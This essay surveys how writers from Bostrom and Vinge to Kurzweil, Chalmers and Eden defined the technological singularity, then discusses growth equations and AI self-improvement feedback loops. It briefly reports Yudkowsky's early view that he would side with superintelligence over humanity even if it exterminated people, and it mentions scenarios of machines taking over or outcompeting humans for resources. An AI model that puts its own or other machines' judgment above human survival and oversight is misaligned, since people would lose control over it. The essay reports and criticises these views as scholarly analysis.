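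Bostrom also made a prediction that does bear on present choices about who builds a superintelligence and for what purpose. He argued that people will create the first superintelligence, or become it, so they can influence its values, and that its technology will let it reshape the world to suit those values. Anyone trying to predict the later world should therefore ask what the superintelligence's makers are likely to want. He called this the track hypothesis, because each plausible set of values defines a track that the world, once on it, would follow to the end.

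Bostrom's argument relies on the makers getting what they intended. He allowed that a superintelligence might end up with unintended values, but only if somebody made a serious mistake, and he didn't estimate how likely that was. If mistakes are common, the makers' wishes are a poor guide to the result, and finding out how to avoid mistakes becomes the more useful work. There is useful work to do in either case. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1997), Bostrom had argued for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the 21st century, so his reason for rejecting Unpredictability can't have been that he thought the event was remote.

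*What is the Singularity?*, a later Transpolitica essay with the same title as the Singularity Institute's page, uses an example from the physicist James Clerk Maxwell. A rock balanced on a ridge could fall into either of two valleys, and a push too small to notice will decide which. Maxwell concluded that prediction becomes impossible there. The essay concludes that people should act before events pass beyond human influence. This makes sense only if they know something about the valleys, such as that a village lies in one and none in the other. Step 1 describes a different kind of ignorance, in which they know nothing about either valley.

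### How fast, and at whose pace

A slow change would let people learn and correct their plans as they went. Hanson came to see timing as the main dispute. On the first full day of the email discussion, he wrote that most thoughtful people would grant that our descendants might become very hard to imagine over a billion years. Vinge thought this was likely to happen within a few years of the first superhuman machines.

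Hanson said that some people picture a single engineer who redesigns itself to be 1% smarter, then uses its extra intelligence to do it again faster. Suppose the first improvement takes 100 days. If every later improvement is equally difficult, each takes about 1% less time than the last, and the engineer would complete infinitely many of them in under 28 years. But if each improvement is 1% more difficult than the last, the extra difficulty cancels out the extra intelligence, so every improvement takes 100 days and the engineer's intelligence doubles about every 19 years. If each is 2% more difficult, each takes longer than the one before.

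Hanson thought that tasks usually do get harder, because people make the easiest improvements first. Schools teach the most valuable ideas early, and further years of schooling eventually add less. Computers had made engineers much more productive for decades without speeding up Moore's law. He also argued that cheaper thinking would raise world output once, without making it grow faster afterward. These examples put the burden of proof on Vinge but don't settle the matter, because they all concern people with better tools, and Vinge was talking about tools that do the designing themselves. But Hanson's own paper, *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), suggested that the economy might switch to a faster mode of growth in about 150 years.

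On the email list, Hanson also objected on historical grounds that progress had sped up enormously over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that processors had become vastly faster over the 20th century without much increase in the rate of progress. Finney replied that there might still be too few computers to make a difference, but that machines would do most of the world's computing within a few decades. Hanson answered that even then the doubling time might be about two years, perhaps too long for Vinge's scenario.

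Finney also suggested that laboratories might produce ideas far faster than people could absorb them, causing a "social shear" in which some push ahead, others hang back, and still others try to hold society together. Hanson thought this was normal in a growing economy, since there have always been more ideas than anyone could put into practice. He may be right about the past, but he doesn't say how wide the gap can get before people stop tolerating it.

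The philosopher Max More forecast "a Surge, not a Singularity", because he expected institutions to determine the pace of change. He was sure that people would eventually build human-level AI, but he didn't think that superintelligence would follow quickly, or that it would transform the world within weeks if it did. He argued that a superhuman mind would still have to wait for experiments, raise money and win the cooperation of slower people and companies. Businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganise their work.

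More's view leaves plenty of room for laws, courts and elections, but it assumes that superhuman minds would still need human organisations. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford assumed much the same when he wrote that those who pass through a singularity would still depend on everyone else for physical power. Vinge disagreed with Benford. He thought that superhuman beings would soon have their own infrastructure and wouldn't especially depend on those who stayed behind. None of the three had evidence about minds of this kind, so the dispute came down to whether a company run by machines would still behave like a company.

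### Yudkowsky's reason for hurrying

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young writer on AI, drew the opposite conclusion from his ignorance. Asked what life would be like after the singularity, he answered "Mu", a Zen reply that rejects the question. He said he didn't know what the singularity would do with humanity, but he wanted it to happen soon, and the target date on his T-shirts was 2005. He also warned readers that he would side with the singularity if he had to choose between it and humanity.

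He reasoned that he couldn't work out what is ultimately good, but that superintelligent minds would be better at working it out, more likely to be moved by it and better able to bring it about. So the best thing to do in the meantime was create greater intelligence. If those minds then exterminated humanity, he argued, they would have reasons so compelling that a human upgraded to their level would agree.

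Yudkowsky never accepted step 1 of Bostrom's argument, so he didn't refute the argument itself. He claimed to know at least one thing about the later world, that its rulers would find out what is good and act on it. This prediction requires moral questions to have true answers that motivate any mind clever enough to find them. He acknowledged that, from the point of view that morality is arbitrary and depends on the observer, he "could be suicidally wrong". His longer reply, *Singularity Analysis* (1998), rates the likelihood of several possible outcomes. He gave a "moderate probability" to superintelligences leaving this universe, with humanity untouched.

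Bostrom's comment rejected an assumption that Yudkowsky's plan depended on. Bostrom thought it was a mistake to expect any sufficiently intelligent being to revolt and pursue a worthy goal. He thought a superintelligence could have the sole purpose of turning the universe into as many park benches as possible, though he found it hard to see why anybody would build one. If he was right, the values that a superintelligence's makers choose matter enormously. Yudkowsky thought it was a terrible idea to give an AI arbitrary goals, because he expected it to misinterpret them. Both men expected superintelligence soon and wanted to influence how it began, but they would have given a programmer nearly opposite advice.

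Yudkowsky later abandoned this position. Goertzel (2015) reviews his ideas alongside Bostrom's argument that advanced AI may threaten humanity's existence. By then Yudkowsky worked for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the institute's own turn towards reducing risks is consistent with him having changed his mind about whether intelligence brings good values with it.

### What Vinge gave up

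Vinge said he sympathized with Yudkowsky's comment and was wary of it for that reason. He observed that many successful ideologies have claimed that something was both good and inevitable, whether or not either claim was true.

Vinge still had an intuition in favour of the strong claim that the future would be unknowable, but he admitted that he had no "killer argument" for it. He defended only a "mild form", in which progress in a superhuman world would be different in kind and less knowable than before. He also described a superhuman mind that people might partly understand. The part that made decisions might be no deeper than a human being but draw on an extraordinarily good unconscious intuition. He thought that if the change came slowly, speculating about such minds would be "a matter of life and death".

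This milder claim leaves room for planning, and Vinge did some. David Brin had listed three broad futures: some form of singularity, self-destruction, or a retreat into traditional society. Vinge liked such scenarios because they help people identify signs to watch for and the safest strategies. He would expect progress to stall if large software projects kept failing and programmers kept to strictly deterministic methods, but he would expect a singularity if the builders of very powerful systems turned to methods that were less predictable and more like biology. Lasting unemployment caused by technology would be another sign of a singularity. He hoped for a slow transition because he considered it safer. He thought one of the few really deadly developments would be a sudden transition during an arms race between two states, each convinced that the first to build a superintelligence would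 win for good.

In the email discussion, Vinge classified the possible outcomes "for planning purposes" as no singularity, a hard takeoff or a soft takeoff. He then ranked some specific possibilities, which by Nielsen's standard is already a prediction. He put first a very hard takeoff from finely distributed computer systems, and second a future in which no singularity happens because people fail to manage the complexity of software.

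Hanson was disappointed. He had organised the debate around Vinge's concept alone to avoid what he called an ["elephant that becomes all things to all people"]. After reading Vinge's classification he gave up, writing "O.K. Uncle". As far as he could tell, Vinge meant only that big changes will come with superhuman minds, and Vinge's dramatic opinions about dates and speed were not part of the concept. The complaint is fair to the definition, which became easier to accept as it became less specific, but less fair to Vinge, who had given Hanson several signs to watch for. Most of those signs concerned software, though, and only unemployment would affect the lives of people outside a laboratory.

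## Attempts to sort and unify the meanings, 2005 to 2016

Vinge had narrowed his concept so much that Hanson found little left to dispute. Seven years later, the inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the word to a much larger public. *The Six Epochs* (2005), the first chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, defines the Singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and affects people so deeply, that human life will be "irreversibly transformed". He expects the transformation to reach nearly every part of life, from business models to death.

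Irreversible transformation is not so unusual on its own. Once farming had fed a region for some generations, too many people lived there to go back to hunting. The definition therefore depends on speed. Kurzweil estimates that the rate of progress doubles every decade, that the whole twentieth century achieved about as much as twenty years would at the pace of 2000, and that the twenty-first will achieve roughly a thousand times more than the twentieth.

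An exponential curve has no special date. If the rate had doubled every decade since 1800, it would have grown about a thousandfold each century, and a forecaster in 1900 could have drawn the same graph with the same steep rise just ahead. The position of what Kurzweil calls the "knee of the curve", where an exponential trend becomes noticeable, depends on the scale of the graph.

Kurzweil accepts that from a mathematician's perspective there is "no discontinuity, no rupture", and that growth rates stay finite. But he thinks that, for the first time, unenhanced people won't be able to think fast enough to keep up, while people who merge with their technology will get smarter along with it. If he is right, the break exists mainly for those who don't merge. His definition leaves open how many of them there would be and whether they would have had any choice.

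In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil redefines the Singularity as an event, the merger of human brains with layers of virtual neurons in the cloud. He expects nanotechnology to make the connection and give people millions of times the computing power that biology gave them. The 2005 chapter had already described this merger, but as the way the transformation would come about rather than as the definition. He stresses that the word is a metaphor for people's present inability to comprehend such a change, and that he doesn't expect anything to become infinite.

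Kurzweil still gives a date of around 2045, but the size of the change he predicts is less stable. Daniel S. Smith, a blogger for The Times of Israel, quotes the 2005 book as defining the Singularity by an expansion of intelligence "by a factor of trillions", and the 2024 book as making a "millions-fold" expansion the core of the definition. On those figures, the factor shrank about a million times while the date stayed the same, so the factor probably doesn't determine the date. The New Republic's review of the later book, *The Prophet*, calls Kurzweil's Singularity "somewhat hard to pin down by design". That seems fairer to the social half of the idea than to the technical half, since an engineer could at least check whether anyone had connected a brain to the cloud.

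### Yudkowsky's three schools

Kurzweil's first chapter quotes von Neumann, Vinge and Good within a few pages of each other, as witnesses to a single coming event. Yudkowsky found this sort of mixture "very annoying" and called it "Singularity paste". Yudkowsky (2007), in *Three Major Singularity Schools*, separated three schools of thought, each with a core claim and a stronger one:

- Accelerating Change, which he associates with Kurzweil, the futurist John Smart and, with a question mark, the writer Alvin Toffler. The core claim is that technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. The strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when a given technology will arrive.
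- Event Horizon, which he associates with Vinge. The core claim is that technology will soon improve on human intelligence, the source of all progress so far, and that this will make the future different in kind. The strong claim is that only an equally smart mind could know what a superhuman mind would do, so the future is absolutely unpredictable.
- Intelligence Explosion, which he associates with Good and himself. The core claim is that minds smarter than any human could use their intelligence to become smarter still. The strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, so intelligence surges far past the human level before physical limits stop it.

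The "more than one" in the last claim works as it does in a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement triggered 0.9 others on average, the chain would die out after about ten improvements. At an average of 1.1, it can keep growing.

Yudkowsky mainly argues that the three core claims support each other, while the strong claims tend to contradict each other. The core claims of Accelerating Change and Intelligence Explosion are compatible because a mind that improves itself is one more way for technology to speed up its own progress. Their strong claims conflict over what would happen if machines reached human level in 2045, with computing speed having doubled every two years until then. Extending that trend smoothly gives 27 more doublings by 2099. But in a 1996 sketch that he later marked obsolete, Yudkowsky assumed that the machines would do the design work and that each doubling would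 take two years of their subjective time. Since each doubling would also make the machines think twice as fast, the first would take two calendar years, the second one year, and the third six months. Unless physical limits intervened, all 27 would be finished before 2049, half a century earlier than the smooth trend predicts.

The strong claims also have incompatible implications for planners. If the first is true, a government could schedule its preparations by date. If the second is true, it has no basis for planning beyond the arrival of the first superhuman mind. If the third is true, it should finish its preparations early, since there may be no time once the process starts.

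Yudkowsky argued that a school of thought about the singularity needs a thesis, with premises that lead to a conclusion, as well as a definition. An old Extropian FAQ had defined the singularity as the inflexion point of technological progress. He asked what made that moment interesting apart from its definition, and what would follow from it. This is a good standard, and Ulam's sentence doesn't meet it. But arguments about machines are easier to put in this form than claims about people, and Yudkowsky doesn't mention work, ownership or government in any of his six claims.

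### Sandberg's nine meanings

Sandberg's 2010 classification was more inclusive and covered the Extropians' version. The table lists his nine meanings and the proponents he names. The last column, added for this report, marks whether each meaning rests on a mechanism, on unpredictability or on a social effect.

| | Meaning | Proponents | Kind of definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Accelerating change: technology grows exponentially or faster, with linked economic growth and social change | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart | Mechanism, loosely; the social change is unspecified |
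| B | Self-improving technology: better technology speeds up the development of more | Gary Flake | Mechanism |
| C | Intelligence explosion: smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | I. J. Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky | Mechanism |
| D | Emergence of superintelligence | Singularity Institute | Mechanism, loosely; only the product is specified |
| E | Prediction horizon: rapid change or superhuman minds make the future impossible to predict | Vernor Vinge | Unpredictability |
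| F | Phase transition: a shift to new forms of organisation, such as posthumans or AI succeeding humanity | Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, Valentin Turchin, Francis Heylighen | Social effect |
| G | Complexity disaster: growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability until there is a crisis | Didier Sornette, Geoffrey West | Mechanism |
| H | Inflexion point: growth stops speeding up and starts to slow down | Extropian FAQ, Theodore Modis | Mechanism, loosely; only the shape of the curve is specified |
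| I | Infinite progress: the rate of progress in some field reaches infinity in finite time | Few, if any | Mechanism, loosely; only the shape of the curve is specified |

Seven of the nine are definitions by mechanism, although four of those qualify only loosely. Phase transition is the only meaning that is mainly about how people live together. Its biological examples include single cells joining to form animals, where the parts specialise, come to depend on the whole, and fall under a new level of control. Similarly, part or all of the human species could become a kind of super-organism. Sandberg points out that the transition is undefined without a detailed model of how the parts behave.

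He also asks whether such transitions converge, which matters for planning. If similar circumstances always lead to the same form of organisation, there may be little to choose beyond the timing, but if they can lead to quite different forms, small decisions about institutions beforehand might matter enormously. Sandberg leaves the question open, and a few examples from biology can't settle it for societies, because people can learn about a transition and object to it.

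Sandberg then condenses the nine meanings into three main groups: accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. He notes that Bostrom drew the same division in 1998. Phase transition, the one meaning that was mainly about society, has no group of its own and drops out of the summary. Most of the paper is about equations for growth.

Some of his other distinctions apply to all nine meanings. A singularity might be local, with one machine or a small group advancing far faster than the rest, or global, with the whole economy changing. It might happen on the timescale of computers, of hardware development, of human lives or of history. A local singularity on a computer's timescale could begin and end inside one building before a court could act, while a global one on a historical timescale would leave time for several generations of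 legislation. A regulator would probably want to know which kind to expect before asking whether Good's mechanism or Kurzweil's curve was behind it.

Sandberg also finds writers confused about whether the important thing is the moment itself, its uniqueness, the process or the long historical trend. Hanson modeled past economic growth as separate hunting, farming and industrial eras, each growing much faster than the last. Sandberg observes that on this account there have already been several singularities, in the sense of phase transitions. That gives people interested in the process some past cases to study, but anyone who insists that the singularity is a unique event will reject the description.

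### Chalmers's argument

The philosopher David Chalmers picked one meaning and worked out what would have to be true for it to happen. In *The Singularity* (2010), he distinguishes a loose sense of the word, in which ever faster technological change has unpredictable consequences, from a strict sense, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. He takes the core sense to lie between them, as an intelligence explosion by Good's mechanism, whether or not the machines also get faster or anything goes to infinity.

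He then defines three levels. AI is artificial intelligence at least equal to an average human's. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises and a conclusion, all on the condition that no "defeater" gets in the way:

1. AI will exist within centuries.
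2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow within decades.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow within decades.
4. Superintelligence will therefore arrive within centuries, give or take a few decades.

These figures are more cautious than Kurzweil's or Vinge's. Chalmers chose them so that the conclusion would be conservative but still worth arguing about. He supports the first premise partly by arguing that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and that a close enough simulation would count as AI. He bases the second on continuing improvements in computer technology. The third is the explosion itself, for which he relies on Good.

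A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Examples could include a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban. Chalmers avoids defining a defeater as whatever prevents a singularity, because the conclusion would then be the nearly trivial claim that there will be a singularity unless something prevents it.

This improves on Good's "unquestionably". Someone who thinks the brain can't be simulated knows which premise to dispute, and someone who expects AI research to stall just above the human level can accept the first two premises and deny the third. Chalmers also openly states his largest assumption, that intelligence is a single thing that can be measured and compared across systems. His definition of AI++ depends heavily on this assumption because it requires a scale, which nobody has, for measuring the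 distance from a mouse to a brilliant human and marking the same distance above that human.

A 2012 post on a philosophy blog, also titled *The Singularity*, praises Chalmers for breaking the subject into theses but calls his focus "both too narrow, and too complex".

The argument is certainly narrow about society. Its conclusion is that a certain kind of machine will exist, and people come into it only as possible defeaters, which could stop the process. A parliament that bans the research is a defeater, but one that taxes the machine's owners or takes the machine into public ownership is not, because the machine exists either way.

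Chalmers also writes that an intelligence explosion might end poverty or end the human race. Neither outcome follows from his four-line argument alone, since each depends on the machine's goals and on who, if anyone, could direct it. He goes on to ask how people could improve the chances of a good outcome, and whether a person copied into a computer would still be the same person.

### Eden's formula

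The computer scientist Amnon Eden tried to unite the competing accounts. He recalls that by 2009 his group had found critics of the singularity unsatisfying because it was unclear what they were attacking. The group ran conference sessions in Barcelona and Munich, then asked supporters and opponents to write for a collection, *Singularity Hypotheses* (2013), whose plural title reflected the different accounts in it. A short rebuttal by a known critic follows each essay. In *The Singularity Controversy* (2016), a report for policymakers, Eden went further and claimed that all careful accounts of a singularity by the middle of the century share three features: superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity. The 2013 collection's definition had left out superintelligence, which its editors thought was implied.

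Ulam's sentence, which Eden calls the "canonical definition", is an awkward case for the formula. It includes acceleration and a break in human affairs, but not superintelligence. If we exclude it because Ulam wasn't giving a careful account, the formula may hold only because "careful" rules out whatever doesn't fit.

Kurzweil raises a different problem, since he describes a smooth curve and denies any mathematical discontinuity. Eden can still include him because Eden uses "discontinuity" in several senses: a turning point in history lasting anything from hours to decades, a jump in a graph of average intelligence, or an event horizon beyond which people can't foresee events. Kurzweil clearly expects a turning point. He only partly accepts the horizon, because he says that people can't yet comprehend the change but also describes it at book length.

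If "discontinuity" is defined loosely enough to include Kurzweil's view, it should probably include the physicist Eric Chaisson's as well. Eden presents Chaisson as a powerful critic who accepts acceleration and superintelligence but rejects discontinuity. Chaisson measures energy flow per unit mass in galaxies, living things and machines, and finds one long rise. He sees no reason to think the next step more important, on a cosmic scale, than earlier increases in complexity. That step could still be a turning point for humans, so he and Kurzweil may disagree less about what will happen than about whether to judge it against cosmic or human history.

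Sandberg, who sat on the board of Eden's thinktank, had already described a case without acceleration. In what he calls a linear takeover, human intelligence stays constant and machine intelligence rises at a steady rate. He quotes Vinge's answer to whether computers will ever be as smart as humans, which was "Yes, but only briefly". Suppose that humans score between 95 and 105, and that machines start at 10 and gain one point a year. The machines reach the lowest human score after 85 years and the highest ten years later, then keep improving. People might well experience those ten years as a sudden break, although the machines improved no faster than before.

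Eden might say that machines above the human level would go on to speed up research, and perhaps they would. But that is the intelligence explosion again, and the takeover has happened without it. He could also point to acceleration in something else, since his list of quantities that might accelerate includes intelligence, computing power per dollar, economic output, energy flow and the spacing of historical milestones. At least one of these will nearly always be speeding up, which makes the formula hard to refute and therefore less informative.

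Eden's other, more useful proposal is that anyone who mentions the singularity should say whether they mean the arrival of superintelligent machines or the amplification of human beings. The distinction goes back to the four routes in Vinge's essay, and it matters in practice because a programme to control machines separate from us has little in common with a programme to connect brains to computers.

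But Eden also judges each branch. He describes the machine scenario as one of the greatest threats to human existence and the human one as humanity's "most magnificent transcendence". Neither judgment follows from whether the greater intelligence arises in machines or in people. Chalmers thought intelligent machines might cure every known disease, and Vinge feared that amplifying human intelligence would produce a sinister elite. Kurzweil, whom Eden cites for the hopeful branch, says that the Singularity will be neither utopian nor dystopian and will also amplify people's power to act on their destructive inclinations. His version doesn't fit neatly into either branch, because machines reach human level first and people then merge with them.

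### Giving up the word

While Eden was looking for a common core, other writers were dropping the term. In a chapter of *Singularity Hypotheses*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that an intelligence explosion was possible. They began by saying that, contrary to what readers might expect, they did not assume that Moore's law would continue, that technological trends were exponential, that progress in AI would accelerate, or that intelligent machines would be conscious. Objections to Kurzweil's curves therefore didn't apply to their argument. Eden's formula requires acceleration, so it's unclear whether they were discussing a singularity.

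In January 2013 the Singularity Institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), keeping the same mission. MIRI (2013) explained that Singularity University had acquired the institute's annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and that the two organisations had agreed on the change to avoid confusion between their brands. MIRI did not cite the ambiguity of "singularity" as a reason, but it reported from its market research that researchers could feel awkward about working somewhere whose name sounded narrow or "partisan", which may reflect the word's reputation.

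Near the start of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom set aside the word "singularity" because people had used it in too many senses and it had picked up utopian and almost religious overtones. Most of these meanings and associations were irrelevant to his argument, which concerned an intelligence explosion and the machines that might result. He may also have wanted to distance himself from his past. According to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, he had met these ideas two decades earlier in the transhumanist movement, whose members expected accelerating technology to converge on the Singularity.

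Some readers of *Superintelligence* reintroduced the term "singularity". *Review of Superintelligence* (2016) describes the book's background story as one developed through "the singularity", and objects to that story. In the reviewer's view, research, development and application continually reshape one another, so a sensible projection can be wrong for a long time. For example, researchers at Xerox PARC predicted the paperless office, but offices then used far more paper. This objection concerns how people adopt and use technology, so it applies whatever the event is called.

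In AI safety, however, Bostrom's view largely prevailed. AISafety.info, an introductory site, reports that people who work on AI alignment no longer use "singularity" much and that earlier writers used it inconsistently. They now discuss an intelligence explosion, or the hard or soft "takeoff" that Vinge also wrote about. These terms allow some finer distinctions than "singularity" does. For example, the researcher Paul Christiano thinks an intelligence explosion is very likely but expects a slow takeoff, while Yudkowsky now thinks that ordinary improvement by human engineers might produce leaps large enough to make recursive self-improvement unnecessary.

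The newer terms have also begun to broaden. AISafety.info warns that their meanings overlap and sometimes change. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses "recursive self-improvement" for everything from AI doing most of the research to humans still doing almost all of it. This breadth is useful in a general model, but a laboratory could announce recursive self-improvement in this sense while its staff worked much as they had before. The word "singularity" also remains in use. The Transpolitica essay *What is the Singularity?* defines it as an unprecedented "radical discontinuity" in human history, triggered by AIs comprehensively more intelligent than people.

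Writers made their definitions more precise mostly by leaving society out. Kurzweil vaguely included business models and death among the things that would change, whereas Chalmers's conclusion concerns only a machine. Writers could have tried to make the social claim as exact as the technical one, for example by specifying how much paid work would disappear or which decisions governments would no longer make. They mostly defined the machine instead, though the later idea of transformative AI defines AI by its effect on the world. The claim that human affairs could not continue was therefore about as vague in 2016 as when Ulam made it in 1958.

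## What growth models say and leave out

Good expected each machine to design a better one, but he didn't estimate how large the gains would be or how quickly they would come. Anyone who writes a growth equation has to decide. A simple equation that Sandberg discusses is

X′ = gX^φ

where X is the quantity that grows, such as knowledge, economic output or machine intelligence, and X′ is how much it grows per year. The constant g sets the pace. The exponent φ (the Greek letter phi) determines how strongly growth depends on what already exists. If X reaches infinity at a definite date, the equation has a finite-time singularity, which is probably the most exact definition by mechanism available.

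### How much depends on the exponent

Dividing the equation by X gives the proportional growth rate, gX^(φ−1). If φ is below 1, this rate falls as X rises. If φ equals 1, the rate stays at g, which is ordinary exponential growth. If φ is above 1, the rate rises as X rises.

To find out where this leads, suppose that X starts at 1. For any φ other than 1, dividing the equation by X^φ and integrating gives

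X^(1−φ) = 1 + (1−φ)gt

where t is the number of years since the start. If φ is below 1, the right-hand side rises forever, and so does X. If φ is above 1, the right-hand side shrinks and reaches zero after 1/((φ−1)g) years. The power on the left is negative in this case, so X has to become infinite for the two sides to match. If φ equals 1, the solution is e^(gt), which is finite on every date.

The table shows the results when g is 0.02, so that X initially grows by 2% a year.

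| φ | First three doublings | Later behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41, 59 and 83 years | Each doubling takes about 41% longer than the last |
| 1 | 35, 35 and 35 years | Every doubling takes the same time |
| 1.1 | 33.5, 31.2 and 29.1 years | Each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last, and X reaches infinity in year 500 |
| 2 | 25, 12.5 and 6.25 years | Each doubling takes half as long as the last, and X reaches infinity in year 50 |

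Changing g cannot turn one kind of growth into another. Doubling g to 0.04 moves the infinity in the bottom row from year 50 to year 25, but exponential growth never reaches infinity, however fast it is. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) has a similar result for AI research. In its simplest model, making researchers more productive speeds up progress but doesn't affect whether each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of the same size. Very fast progress alone is therefore not evidence of an approaching singularity.

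The equation also lets X grow without limit, even when φ is 0.5. It therefore can't describe a machine whose gains keep halving, a possibility that *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) also raises. Sandberg suggests a logistic curve for knowledge, in case the number of useful facts to discover is limited. Such a curve looks exponential at first and then flattens.

These curves are hard to distinguish using early data. If X starts at 1 and grows by about 2% a year, after fifty years it reaches 2.67 on a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100, 2.72 on an exponential curve, and 2.87 on a curve with φ = 1.1. Small measurement errors could hide these differences. Yet X never passes 100 on the logistic curve, while on the curve with φ = 1.1 it becomes infinite in year 500.

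### Why the infinity is not a forecast

Sandberg describes economists who ruled out all values of φ except 1. They excluded values above 1 because knowledge would become infinite at a finite date, and values below 1 because it would have been zero at a finite date in the past. With φ at 0.5 in the example, knowledge would have been zero a hundred years before the start. Sandberg objects that a simple model of a complicated process doesn't have to hold for all time, since it can describe one century accurately even if it is useless for the next.

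World population is the best-known case. In the economist Michael Kremer's model, more people produce more inventions and better technology feeds more people, so population follows the equation with φ equal to 2. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues extended a curve of this kind and calculated that it would make population infinite by 2026. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024) contrasts this with a projection that population will level off at about 11 billion by 2100.

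The infinity correctly implied that the trend had to end. But the trend ended around 1970, more than fifty years before the calculated date, when the population was still only a few billion. Nothing in the equation explained why. Sandberg mentions one explanation, that people began having fewer children and investing more in each.

A model that predicts infinite growth at some date must stop applying before then, but when it stops can't be calculated from the model. Suppose physical limits prevent X from going above 10. With φ at 2, the curve reaches 10 in year 45, so the equation must fail by then, and it may fail in year 20 for some other reason.

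### Jumps between growth rates

Hanson explains economic history without an exponent above 1. The economy grows exponentially within each of his three eras, and a major new technology raises g from one era to the next. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) quotes his doubling times: 250,000 years for hunters, 900 years for farmers, and 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. Doubling became nearly 280 times faster in the first jump and 60 times faster in the second. Another jump of between 60 and 280 times would give a doubling time of three weeks to three months. Hanson suggests a month, or possibly a week.

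An economy that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year. At today's pace, that much growth would take 180 years. This would upend most people's lives even though output would remain finite. But the equation doesn't predict when the growth rate g will jump, and two past jumps are weak evidence for the size of a third.

Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, models two eras of machine improvement with different growth exponents. He defines a weak singularity as the moment when machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, and a strong one as machine intelligence approaching infinity in finite time. While human engineers do the design work, their intelligence stays constant and machines improve exponentially. Once machines are as intelligent as the engineers, they take over the design work, and the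 exponent in the growth equation rises from 1 to 2.

In Kendiukhov's example, machines start at a hundredth of the human level and double in ability every 18 months. The weak singularity comes after ten years and the strong one about 2.2 years later. An error in the starting level matters surprisingly little, because each factor of ten shifts the date by less than five years. The exponent matters far more, and if it rose only to 1.1, the strong singularity would come about 22 years after the weak one. If the growth rate rose only with the logarithm of machine intelligence, growth would speed up forever but never reach infinity. Kendiukhov acknowledges that we can't tell from the present trend which of these will happen. He also uses processor speed as a very rough substitute for intelligence.

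Kendiukhov also claims that if the strong singularity occurs, every other kind must have occurred too. That holds for any definition that sets a threshold for machine intelligence, since an infinite quantity exceeds every threshold. Applying the claim to Ulam's sentence requires a further premise about what the machines do to human affairs. Kendiukhov accepts that physical limits rule out infinite intelligence, so nothing will literally meet the strong definition.

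### Inside and outside the machine

Time in the equations is measured in calendar years, but a machine that runs twice as fast does two years of thinking in one. Hutter therefore distinguishes insiders (minds that run as software) from outsiders (ordinary humans who watch them).

In the worked example, the two groups could describe the same events very differently. Suppose X is the insiders' speed, and it doubles about every 35 years on their own clocks. For them, this is exponential growth, with φ equal to 1. On the outsiders' clocks, each doubling takes half as long as the last, as in Yudkowsky's 1996 sketch, so φ equals 2 and X becomes infinite in year 50. The insiders never reach that point, because they live through infinitely many of their own years before the outsiders' year 50.

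Hutter asks whether this speed explosion is an intelligence explosion at all. If everything in the insiders' world sped up equally, they might notice nothing unusual. Outsiders would notice a great deal at first and could record what the insiders did to study it in slow motion, but they would fall further and further behind until they could measure only coarse statistical properties. Hutter adds that maximally compressed information looks like random noise, so outsiders might not recognise what they saw as intelligence. He asks whether an intelligence explosion has happened if neither group experiences one.

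The outsiders' fate depends on how much matter the insiders turn into computers. If the insiders keep improving computers made from a fixed amount of matter, outsiders may be able to watch from a safe distance. If the insiders instead turn more and more matter into computers, Hutter expects them to compete with humans for resources and win. The insiders' speed could follow the same curve in both cases.

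### Three feedback loops

Researchers have recently used models to try to measure the exponent for AI research. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, separates three loops through which AI could improve AI. In each loop, if doubling the inputs more than doubles the output, and the output becomes the next round's input, each doubling comes sooner than the last. This corresponds to an exponent above 1.

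| Loop | What AI takes over | Main delay | Estimated output from each doubling of input | Chance that the loop accelerates on its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research on algorithms, data and training | About three months to train a new model | 1.2 doublings, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6 | About 50% |
| Chip technology | Research at chip designers and equipment makers | Many months to print new chips | About 5 doublings in the past, probably fewer for research labour alone | About 65% |
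| Chip production | Building and running chip factories, including mining the materials | Years to build a factory | One doubling if robots build robots, more if they also improve them | About 80% |

Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over the loops in this order, with each continuing to run as the next begins. They put the chance of acceleration at about 75% once the first two work together and 90% with all three. They describe these estimates as very rough and exclude regulation, conflict and other human obstacles.

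For software, the range runs from well below 1 to well above it, so the evidence doesn't settle whether progress would speed up or fade. The loop most likely to accelerate is also the slowest to start. In the gradual scenario, software and chip design are too weak to accelerate progress on their own, so progress begins at roughly the pace of 2020 to 2024 and becomes extremely fast only as robots build more factories. Governments would then have years to see the acceleration coming.

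The loops can also weaken as they run. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), research capacity eventually grows only as fast as the slower of two processes: the growth of effective computing power and the decline in the share of tasks that only humans can do. Extra computing power helps little if people still have to do an essential part of every experiment.

### The calculation of 2026

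In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026), the economist Tom Cunningham and eight co-authors try to find out where AI research stands now. They avoid using "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems and employs two of the authors, explains in a research note that some people use the phrase for any feedback from AI to AI research, and others only for feedback that is fully autonomous or makes growth faster than exponential.

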